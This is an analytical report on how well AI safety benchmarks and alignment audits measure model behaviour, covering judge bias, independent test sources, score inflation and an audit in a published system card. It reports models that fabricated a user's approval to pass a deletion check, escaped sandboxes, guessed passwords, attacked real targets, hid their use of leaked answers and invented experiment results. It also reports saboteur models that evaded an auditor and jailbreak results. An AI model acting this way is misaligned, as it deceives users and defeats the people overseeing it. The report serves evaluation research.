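Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

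In a smaller comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, using the same scoring method predicted similar model rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Two benchmarks that both used a language-model judge tended to rank models alike, and once the researchers accounted for this, measuring the same concept no longer predicted greater similarity. If T's suite and an outside suite both use J as the judge, their agreement could therefore come largely from J.

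BBQ, a widely reported benchmark for social bias, appears to measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on it correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ gives a short passage and asks questions that the passage may not answer, so a model can choose a stereotyped answer because it reasons badly. A test of misreporting could similarly measure how well a model reads logs instead.

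Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because "refusal" or "bias" may cover several different properties, as Desai and colleagues point out. They also used only single-turn tests, which are much simpler than T's scenarios. Still, T's developer can't assume that any given published honesty test is a suitable standard for T's suite.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' results on 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Replacing a single score per model with separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error in predicting passes and failures (log-loss) from 0.322 to 0.258. This is evidence against a single tendency to refuse behind the results. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably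 because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it. Even without them, two scores predicted better than one.

This affected the search for biased items. Thirteen items showed DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models when the researchers matched the models on overall score, but only one did when they matched them separately on each of the three types of request. Most of the apparent bias may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score. T's developer could make the same mistake by matching models on a general honesty score and then blaming T's style for a real difference in how carefully the models report figures.

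The narrower matching could also have hidden real differences. Stewart and colleagues estimated each model's tendency to refuse from the same items they were checking. For instance, a developer's advantage across all the copyright items would count as a greater tendency to refuse. They also had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and two language models judged all the answers.

### Records of behaviour in use

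Records of a model's real work don't depend on what a test writer thought to include, and they are closer to what the developer wants to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that some harms may surface only in deployment. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their models after release and can compare what they find with what their tests predicted.

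*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to compare two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave. One used "challenging prompts", selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other took ordinary conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply.

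Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties, because no model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism. T writes its scenarios to bring out a fault, so they resemble the challenging prompts. The scenarios may expose misreporting well but predict poorly whether a new version of S will misreport more often at work.

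Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulated replies did no better on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. They initially seemed to predict clearly better than the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found an error that had weakened the prompts' predictions. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

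The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", a behaviour close to misreporting in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. T's scenarios also use simulated tools, so T's developer should check whether S behaves differently with real ones.

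Even the measured rates of real misbehaviour depend on the grader. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the simulated replies and the real ones. If that model overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, both the predicted and the measured rates will omit it, so the two will still agree. T's developer would have the same problem if T or J screened S's real work.

Complaints from users avoid that problem but overrepresent faults that users can notice. Suppose S makes 1,000 false reports about failed tests and 1,000 about multi-day jobs. Users discover 20% of the first kind, because the program soon breaks, and 1% of the second. The developer therefore receives 200 complaints about failed tests and 10 about multi-day jobs. T's suite, which has many scenarios about failed tests and none about multi-day jobs, would appear to match the complaint record well.

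A random audit gives a fairer picture. People unconnected with T could draw 300 long jobs at random and compare S's report on each with the full logs. If they found no false reports, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate in such jobs is below about 1%, provided the logs are complete and the auditors can recognise a misleading report.

Even a large audit is likely to miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their automated search would find anything that occurred at least ten times. A fault with a true rate of 0.003% would produce about 20 cases in that sample, and very rarely fewer than ten, so they set their detection limit at that rate. Below it, finding nothing is weak evidence that a fault is absent. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance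 of appearing in a sample of 1 million. If such a failure would be catastrophic, the developer can't wait for it to appear in the records. Planting it in a copy of S inside a closed test environment is a safer way to find out whether the suite would catch it.

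## Adding items from independent sources

If the blind trial shows that T's suite misses most of the faults outsiders planted, the developer can add scenarios written by other authors. An author from outside the company still isn't independent of T if they have read the same brief or are using a model that learned from T.

### What makes a source independent

A source of items is independent of T if knowing what T overlooks doesn't help predict what the source overlooks. The developer can judge this by looking for anything that might lead both to make the same error.

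| Possible common cause | How it could produce the same error | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The new author is a model that learned from T's answers | Whether T's outputs went into its training |
| Base model | Both models inherit the same habits from pre-training | Which base model each one started from |
| Behaviour description | The brief defines misreporting as a false statement, so nobody writes about misleading omissions | Whether outsiders wrote their own definition first |
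| Prompts | Every author receives T's best scenarios as examples and copies the plots | What examples and templates each author saw |
| Reviewers | The same two employees reject every scenario about a multi-day job as too complicated | Who can reject items, and which ones they rejected |
| Incentives | The author wants another contract and avoids scenarios that might delay a release | Who pays, and who can block publication |

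The behaviour description is easy to overlook because every author needs one to know what to test. In a project described by Anthropic, participants in its fellows programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. The scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. If T and an outside writer both work from a description with such a flaw, their scenarios may agree because of that flaw.

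One remedy is to tell some outsiders only the test's name and purpose. They may then test something slightly different, so the developer should compare their definition with T's before comparing scores.

Even authors with no common cause on this list will share some errors, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

### Five sources compared

| Source | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed | Main costs |
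|---|---|---|---|
| Outside human writers | T's style, and situations that T doesn't think of | Situations that people don't think of either | Skilled time, so there will be few items |
| Models from other developers | T's style and favourite plots | Errors that leading models have in common | Little per item, but people must check them |
| Incident and deployment records | Unrealistic settings, and real situations that no author imagined | Faults that nobody noticed, and new uses of S | Protecting privacy, and rebuilding files and tools |
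| External evaluators | The developer's control over definitions, items and scoring | Ideas common to the whole field, and reliance on the developer for access | Fees, and time with S before its release |
| Items withheld from T | S's practice on those particular items | T's omissions, if T wrote the items | Secrecy, and replacements once the items leak |

A 2026 trial of Anthropic's own pre-release audit included three models acting as saboteurs. The automated auditor surfaced only one of them by itself, and catching the other two required evidence from a human auditor's manual review. This is some evidence for having people read what an automated audit produces, but it doesn't show that people write better scenarios than models do.

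Incident records are a practical source of test items for a developer that already monitors its models. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during both training and deployment, and also uses fixed tests and adversarial audits. To turn an incident into an item, someone rebuilds the files, tools and messages up to the moment when the model could have misreported, then lets S continue from there.

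External evaluators can test a model before its public release. As part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own alignment tests on three of the company's models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. Such ties matter for T's suite if they lead an evaluator to overlook what T overlooks, but an evaluator without them could do the same after reading the same papers as the developer's staff.

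Withheld items are useful because developers work to improve on the tests they know about. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios. Researchers then explored a broad range of new simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour. Rerunning the original scenarios would not have uncovered these new problems, though the result doesn't prove that the earlier progress was narrow, because the settings were different.

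### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with four OpenAI models for comparison:

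- **Protecting instructions.** Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on one test of whether a user could extract a secret password.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models were generally less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to prompts designed to get round their safeguards.
- **False statements.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.
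- **Scheming.** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and support for misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 and o4-mini performed much like Anthropic's models, but that the tests raised concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

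OpenAI's account describes no serious fault that its own tests had missed. Anthropic's results for the reasoning models matched what OpenAI had already found, and most of the weaknesses were in areas OpenAI was already working on. Anthropic also tested some subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI regards these tests as further confirmation that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

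OpenAI's tests may have had few gaps in the areas Anthropic covered, or the two companies may look for much the same things and so have the same gaps. The exchange can't distinguish these explanations because neither company had an independent list of faults to check against. It also wasn't an experiment on teacher and student models.

The choice of items can also count against the home model. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude conversations that human testers had found while trying to break particular OpenAI models. Both Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI says is to be expected because the conversations targeted its own models. T's developer would create the same bias by keeping only scenarios that S had failed in a pilot, or by taking every incident from S's own records. Such items are useful for checking whether the developer has fixed a fault, but not for comparing S fairly with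 another model.

Scoring also affected the results. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the two did about equally well once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

A second exchange may follow. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with both rivals, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* said a deal was close. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

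### When researchers test their own teaching programmes

Education research provides much more evidence on what happens when the same party teaches and tests. Researchers who design a reading programme often write the test that measures whether it works, while other studies use an existing test. Both kinds of study usually report an effect size, which is the difference in average score between pupils who took the programme and those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

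*How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies of school programmes from 12 earlier reviews. Effect sizes were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. But they were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published studies as in unpublished ones. If researchers running small trials tend to write their own tests, part of the gap between experimenter-made and independent tests may come from trial size.

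*Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) controlled for such differences, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research on education programmes. A summary by EdCentral puts the sample at 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes. The paper sorted tests by whether the programme's developer, the researchers running the study or an outsider had made them, and divided the outsiders' tests into broad and narrow ones. Tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme still showed larger effects than outsiders' tests, and neither the quality of the studies nor the choice of pupils explained the gap. What these tests measured seemed to overlap only slightly with what the outsiders' tests measured.

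Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, looked for an explanation in pupils' answers to individual questions, using 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. The gap in effect size between researcher-developed and independent tests was 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Allowing for how much the effect varied between questions reduced the gap to 0.12, so an advantage concentrated in a few questions that used the programme's own language could explain only about 15% of it. The rest could come from an advantage spread across all the questions, which DIF analysis of T's own items would also miss.

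The larger effects may be real. Gilbert and Soland point out that an independent test may cover little of what a programme teaches and so miss real learning. A test by the programme's author may detect that learning, but also gains that don't extend beyond the test. Which error matters more depends on the claim. T's own test is a reasonable way to check whether S learned what T taught. But to predict how honestly S reports its work for users, the developer needs the gains to extend to situations that T didn't choose.

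### Audit items inside a test

Schools judged by exam results face a related problem called score inflation, in which scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does. American researchers usually detect it by comparing a state's exam with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with few direct consequences for schools. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report that average scores on New York's eighth-grade mathematics exam rose nearly seven times as much over three years as the state's NAEP scores did over a four-year period that included those three years.

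A separate test like NAEP isn't always available, and pupils may not try as hard on it. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore proposed putting audit items in the exam itself. These questions test the same subject but avoid the predictable features of the ordinary ones. If pupils do much better on the ordinary questions, their scores may be inflated.

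Koretz and Béguin describe two kinds of preparation that inflate scores, and each calls for a different audit item. With reallocation, teachers shift time from topics the exam omits to topics it covers. Pupils do improve on the tested topics, but those topics no longer represent the whole subject. Content audit items detect this by testing the omitted topics. With coaching, pupils learn incidental details of the questions. For example, exam questions on Pythagoras's theorem often use triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5, so a pupil can memorise the numbers instead of learning the theorem. A style audit item would use a triangle whose sides aren't whole numbers.

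Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried the idea three times with New York mathematics exams in three grades. In two trials they inserted their own audit items, though in one of these the state allowed at most four per exam form. In the third, they used new exam questions on topics that the state had not tested before. A lower score on audit items proves little, because those items might simply be harder. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap between ordinary and audit items was larger where earlier research suggested more test preparation, such as among pupils who had narrowly missed the proficiency mark the year before. The gap was larger in many of the comparisons, but a number of others showed no such difference. Audit items can detect score inflation, but a small set of them may miss it.

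T's training could inflate S's score in both ways, so S needs both content and style audit items. Content items would cover situations that T omits, such as multi-day jobs. Style items would keep a failed check but change the features that recur in T's scenarios, such as the hurried user who asks for a summary.

If school examiners include audit items from the first year, they have a baseline from before any coaching, but they don't yet know which features of the exam will become predictable. If they wait to find out, they lose the baseline. T's developer can avoid this choice by keeping a copy of S from before T trained it to report its work. Suppose this earlier copy fails 20% of T's scenarios and 20% of the audit items, while the trained S fails 2% and 11%. Training improved S by 18 percentage points on T's scenarios but only 9 on the audit items, so half the improvement didn't carry over.

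The analogy is imperfect because schoolteachers adapt their lessons to an exam that someone else wrote, whereas T supplied the lessons and then wrote the exam. The studies of researchers' own tests are closer to T's position, but people who develop a programme may want it to succeed, and T may have no such motive. The education research gives good reason to expect some inflation in T's suite, but it can't be used to estimate how much, partly because a difference in pupils' standardised scores can't be converted into a difference in S's failure rate.

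### Why a second author helps more than extra items

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, treats a test as a sample from several sources of variation. For T's suite, these include the choice of items and the choice of author. Some authors write scenarios that make S look safer than it is, and others do the opposite. An author's effect is the average error that their scenarios produce.

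Suppose author effects have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or 0.04, and individual items have a variance of 0.09. These are assumptions. The item variance is about what pass-or-fail items have when a model fails a tenth of them. With k authors and N items split equally between them, the standard error of the overall failure rate is

√(0.04² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k + 0.09 / N)

where ρ is the correlation between the effects of any two authors.

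| Authors | Total items | Correlation (ρ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | – | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | – | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 400 | 0.5 | 3.5 points |

With one author and 400 items, the author contributes 0.0016 to the variance and the items contribute 0.09/400, or 0.000225. More items from T reduce only the items' contribution, which is already small, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4 points. Four independent authors can reach the same standard error with 75 items in total.

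Each additional author adds to the cost, since the developer has to find and brief them. If recruiting an author costs as much as writing 100 items, and the authors are independent, it is most economical to get about 75 items from each. Since S fails only 2% of T's scenarios, both kinds of variance would probably be smaller than assumed here, so the developer should estimate them from S's own results.

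That estimate is misleading when author effects are correlated, because an error the authors share doesn't show in the spread of their results. If ρ is 0.5, the spread reflects only half the variance in author effects. A developer who assumed the authors were independent would calculate a standard error of about 2.1 points, but the real one is 3.5.

### Mixing sources for S

For S, the developer could proceed as follows:

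1. **Have outsiders write the content list.** If the developer already has an outside list from checking the coverage of T's suite, it can use the same one.
2. **Ask every source for items under every heading.** If only the human writers covered multi-day jobs, nobody could tell whether a high failure rate came from the writers or the subject.
3. **Reserve anchors.** The developer sets aside some outside items under each heading to use in tests for DIF. They never go into training or T's prompts.
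4. **Decide what disagreement will mean.** The developer writes this down before S takes the test, along with how large a gap has to be to count and how to weight the sources.
5. **Hide authorship from the judge.** All the scenarios use the same file layout and the same scoring rules, and the judge receives the transcripts in random order. Afterwards, the developer asks the judge to guess who wrote each scenario. If it does much better than chance, the disguise has failed.
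6. **Report each source's result before combining them.**

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers who don't fix their analysis in advance are too free to choose a convenient one later. Similarly, a developer who dislikes the outsiders' result can always find something wrong with their scenarios. An agreement for S might read like this.

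| Result | What the developer will do |
|---|---|
| All sources give similar, low rates | Report the combined rate, for the situations on the list |
| Human writers and records both give clearly higher rates than T | Use T's scenarios only to find faults, and estimate the failure rate without them |
| One source gives a much higher rate than the rest | Have two people read all its failures, and treat confirmed ones as real |
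| T gives the highest rate | Treat confirmed failures as real, since T may know S's weak points |

Suppose each of four sources supplies 100 items. S fails 2 of the items written by T, 2 written by another developer's model U, 9 written by people, and 11 rebuilt from records. The combined failure rate is 6%. If all four sources had the same underlying rate, differences this large would arise only about 1% of the time. Under the agreement, the developer stops using T's items to estimate the failure rate.

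The usual 95% interval for 24 failures out of 400 is about 4% to 9%. This interval assumes that the only uncertainty comes from the choice of items. Treating the four sources as a sample of possible sources widens it to between 0% and about 13%, because their results differ too much to predict a fifth source's result precisely. Publishing only the 6% failure rate would hide this uncertainty.

The developer also shouldn't use Yuan and colleagues' combination method to set the weights, because it could give less weight to the sources that found the fault.

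### When several models agree

T and U come from different companies, and the scenarios written by each produced a 2% failure rate. This agreement does not establish that 2% is right and that the human writers' scenarios are unusual, because both models may write about the same easy situations after being trained on similar text. If so, adding more models like them would produce more agreement without making the 2% any more accurate.

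The same can happen when models check each other's judgement. Suppose one of T's scoring rules has a 10% chance of being bad, meaning that it lets a real fault pass. The developer asks three other models to review the rule. Each always approves a good rule and approves a bad one 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a bad rule 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and three approvals lower the chance that T's rule is bad from 10% to 0.3%.

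Now suppose that a fifth of bad rules fool every model for the same reason. For example, all the models might have learned that a good summary leaves out anything that didn't affect the result. Each model approves the remaining bad rules 12.5% of the time, independently of the others. Its error rate is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so testing the models one at a time wouldn't distinguish this case from the previous one. But three approvals now only lower the chance that T's rule is bad to 2.2%, and a hundred would leave it there.

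The developer can look for such an error by giving the models some rules that people already know are bad, such as a rule that would have passed a report a user complained about. If all the models approve the same bad rules, their agreement on T's rule is weak evidence that the rule is sound, and a person should check it against real cases.

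## Applying the checks to a published alignment audit

Related models also check one another in real audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports pre-release tests, describes an audit in which other Claude models questioned the new model and scored its behaviour. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards because anyone can use it. Anthropic doesn't name the models that taught the new model, so readers can't tell whether a teacher was testing its student. Outside assessors will often lack the same information about the systems they review.

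### How the audit worked

Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, largely handwritten, and ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared. In a session, an investigator model receives a description and probes how the model under test (the target) behaves in that situation. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation to try something else. Some sessions give the target real tools on an isolated computer, and some begin from records of real work inside Anthropic. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including false claims that a task is complete.

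On the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models.

### The table of roles

| Role | Who filled it | What Anthropic leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public and private sources, plus synthetic data from "other models" | Which models, and what they wrote |
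| Training grades | Crowd workers' preferences and automatic graders | Which models, if any, did the grading |
| Behaviour description | Claude's constitution guides training and defines one audit dimension | Who wrote the other dimensions |
| Items | People wrote most of the descriptions, and the investigators turned them into conversations | Who wrote the rest |
| Simulated users and tools | Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant without its safeguards | How far results differed between the two |
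| Judge | Mythos 5 | How often its scores match human ones |

The card does not establish that Mythos 5 was one of the "other models". An assessor should write "unknown" and reason as if it were one of them.

The handwritten descriptions improve on T's suite because a person can ask for a situation that no model would have generated. But the investigator still writes most of what the target sees. If the description calls for a job lasting several days, Mythos 5 may set the length of the log, where the failure appears and what the user asks at the end. In the Bloom experiments, changing only the model that played the user could almost eliminate the difference between a planted model and an ordinary one. A second investigator that is a variant of the first probably adds little variety.

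Training and testing are also linked, less obviously, by the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. If the constitution doesn't cover some kind of misleading summary, training might not discourage it, and the audit's score for constitution violations might not reflect it. The audit's separate score for important omissions might still reveal the problem.

### Overlap with training

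Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. This rules out the most direct kind of overlap. The same plot could still appear in both training and evaluation in different words, and Anthropic doesn't report results separately for scenarios with and without a close match in the training data.

The training review gives an example of how models can miss a problem in training. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and training rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic had tested its training environments against older models, which weren't capable enough to find certain hacks, and it hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving the process. People noticed the problem while reading transcripts during training. A full audit then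 found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed these from future training runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on them.

Anthropic built a test for the password guessing only after people had seen the behavior. In that test, every production Claude model tried to get past the login screen in every run.

### The listed blind spots

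Anthropic names seven possible blind spots in the audit:

1. Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would.
2. Flaws in the isolated computers can reveal to the model that it is in a test.
3. Coverage of very long tasks is limited.
4. The investigator plays any other agents, which may not reproduce how real agents interact.
5. Most sessions are in English.
6. The audit mostly uses jailbreaks to study misuse, and doesn't look for subtler changes in the model's alignment afterwards.
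7. More scenarios should involve tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

The list doesn't mention that the investigators, judge and target belong to the same model family. Longer tasks and more languages wouldn't compensate for this, because a judge that finds a misleading summary acceptable will pass it in any language and after a task of any length.

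The list also doesn't say how much of real use each item accounts for. For T's suite, an outside list of situations showed that 30% of relevant use was missing, which put bounds on the overall failure rate. The same calculation for the Claude audit would require knowing how much real use involves very long tasks or groups of agents. Anthropic doesn't present the audit's scores as failure rates. It says that their absolute values partly reflect the mix of scenarios and that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

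### Whether the judge favours other Claude models

One experiment in the card partly addresses the concern that the judge belongs to the same model family as the system it grades. Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and told them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another leading model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told the transcript came from Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, which implies that Mythos 5, the audit's judge, did not show one.

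This result is reassuring about labels but provides little evidence about style or standards. Suppose a transcript deserves a score of q, and the judge adds b points when told that Claude wrote it and s points for habits it shares with other Claude models, whatever the label. The scores with and without the Claude label are q + s + b and q + s, so the difference is b, and s cancels out. Preference leakage works through s, since judges in those experiments favoured their own student models without being able to recognise them.

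To measure s, Anthropic could have people and another company's model score a sample of the same transcripts. Anthropic reports that experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, but it doesn't say how often they agreed with Mythos 5's scores. A search for biased scenarios would also need models from other families. Anthropic discusses only comparisons between Claude models, which wouldn't reveal a leniency that benefits them all equally.

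Leniency in the judge is less of a problem for the comparison with Mythos 5 than it seems, because Mythos 5 apparently judged its own transcripts as well as those of Mythos 5.1. If it scored itself too leniently, the improvement would look smaller than it was. But the scenarios could still have favoured Mythos 5.1 if they resembled its training more closely.

### Four results on honesty

The card also makes it possible to compare tests of related behaviours, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

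| Test | What counts as a failure | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Claiming that unfinished work is complete | Less common than in earlier models |
| Classifier on training episodes | A final report that clearly contradicts what the model did | 0.18%, against 0.16–0.30% for other recent models |
| MASK, a public benchmark | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | More common than in Claude models released since Mythos Preview |
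| Coding tasks with a leaked answer | Using the answer without telling the user | 70.1% |

These results are compatible because they concern different behaviours. The MASK failures came largely from system prompts that told the model to say, for example, that the moon landing was faked, and the model complied because it classed the request as low-harm. The model's behaviour with leaked answers is closer to S's habit of leaving awkward facts out of a summary. On the leaked-answer tasks, Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 5 and was not clearly different from Mythos 5. A suite that tested only for false claims of completion would show progress but miss an omission that remains very common.

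The 0.18% is probably an undercount. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it would probably miss a summary that misleads with a true statement.

### Evidence from outside the audit

The card gives no detection rate for models with planted behaviours in this audit. The nearest evidence is the earlier trial with three saboteur models, in which Anthropic's automated auditor found only one without help.

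Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activations in words, to compare what the model represented internally with what it wrote. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a game and reported that the second had won decisively in its runs. It had no way to run code, and the descriptions of its activations included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is strong evidence of a real fault. But most of the analysis covered transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and another Claude-based investigator looked for the discrepancies. The method can help explain known failures, but it is unlikely to find failures that monitoring misses.

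Monitoring of use inside Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user giving that approval. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but it was automated and could have missed some.

The evidence most awkward for the audit came from external testing. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity, partly because the models didn't hide what they had done. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents, and that its internal evaluations did not.

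A more serious incident involved Mythos 5, the model that served as judge. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

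A model that accepts this excuse for itself might also accept it from a model it is judging. This is an inference, because Järviniemi and colleagues studied how Mythos 5 acts, not how it grades. Anthropic could test it by having Mythos 5 grade transcripts that contain the same excuse and that people have already marked as failures.

Some external testing assessed capability rather than alignment. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined whether Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

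### Mythos 5's review and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it to review a near-final draft of the alignment section. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate and "unusually candid", and that the figures it had spot-checked matched the data. Its reservations were about omissions, for example that the list of blind spots left out gaps staff had identified, including thin coverage of scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours.

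Anthropic broadly agreed with the review. It replied that the main internal discussion had been about behaviours too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions, and it regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests. The arithmetic partly supports this view, since a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only about a 34% chance of appearing in 4,100 sessions.

A behaviour can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Across Mythos 5.1's training, a classifier flagged misuse of credentials in 0.43% of episodes. When Anthropic gave the model a login screen but no password, it tried to get in every time. The two measures use different definitions, but the contrast shows how much more often a behaviour can appear in the right scenario. Test authors can therefore partly fix thin coverage of rare behaviours by writing scenarios around the triggers or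 planting the behaviour in a copy of the model.

The review was a useful check on whether Anthropic had published what its staff knew. It was a much weaker check on what the staff and Mythos 5 had all missed, because the reviewer had already served as investigator and judge.

### Which claims survive

| Claim about Mythos 5.1 | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| It has particular faults, such as guessing passwords and using leaked answers without saying so | Yes, in the tested situations |
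| It behaves better than Mythos 5 | Yes for the audit's scenarios, with some doubt about whether the gain extends beyond them |
| It behaves slightly worse than Opus 5 | Probably for the audit's scenarios, but the gap is small and a judge from another family might not find it |
| It misbehaves in less than a stated share of real use | Not from the audit, and monitoring supports only a rate of detected misbehaviour inside Anthropic |
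| It has no serious hidden fault | No |

The second and third claims are comparisons, which is how Anthropic recommends using the audit's scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly says that when the company calls a new model safer than the last one, it means only that the new model got better results on a particular collection of tests.

Anthropic doesn't make the last claim either. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment harm from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that followed the cybersecurity incidents. So evidence from outside its alignment audit changed its overall judgement.

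### Version 5.2 and awareness of the test

Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in how the new system card describes training, so the first row of the table probably still applies. His outline of the card lists testing by the UK AI Security Institute and a check on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through shared software in the institute's test, so the items in the registry check seem to be based on that incident.

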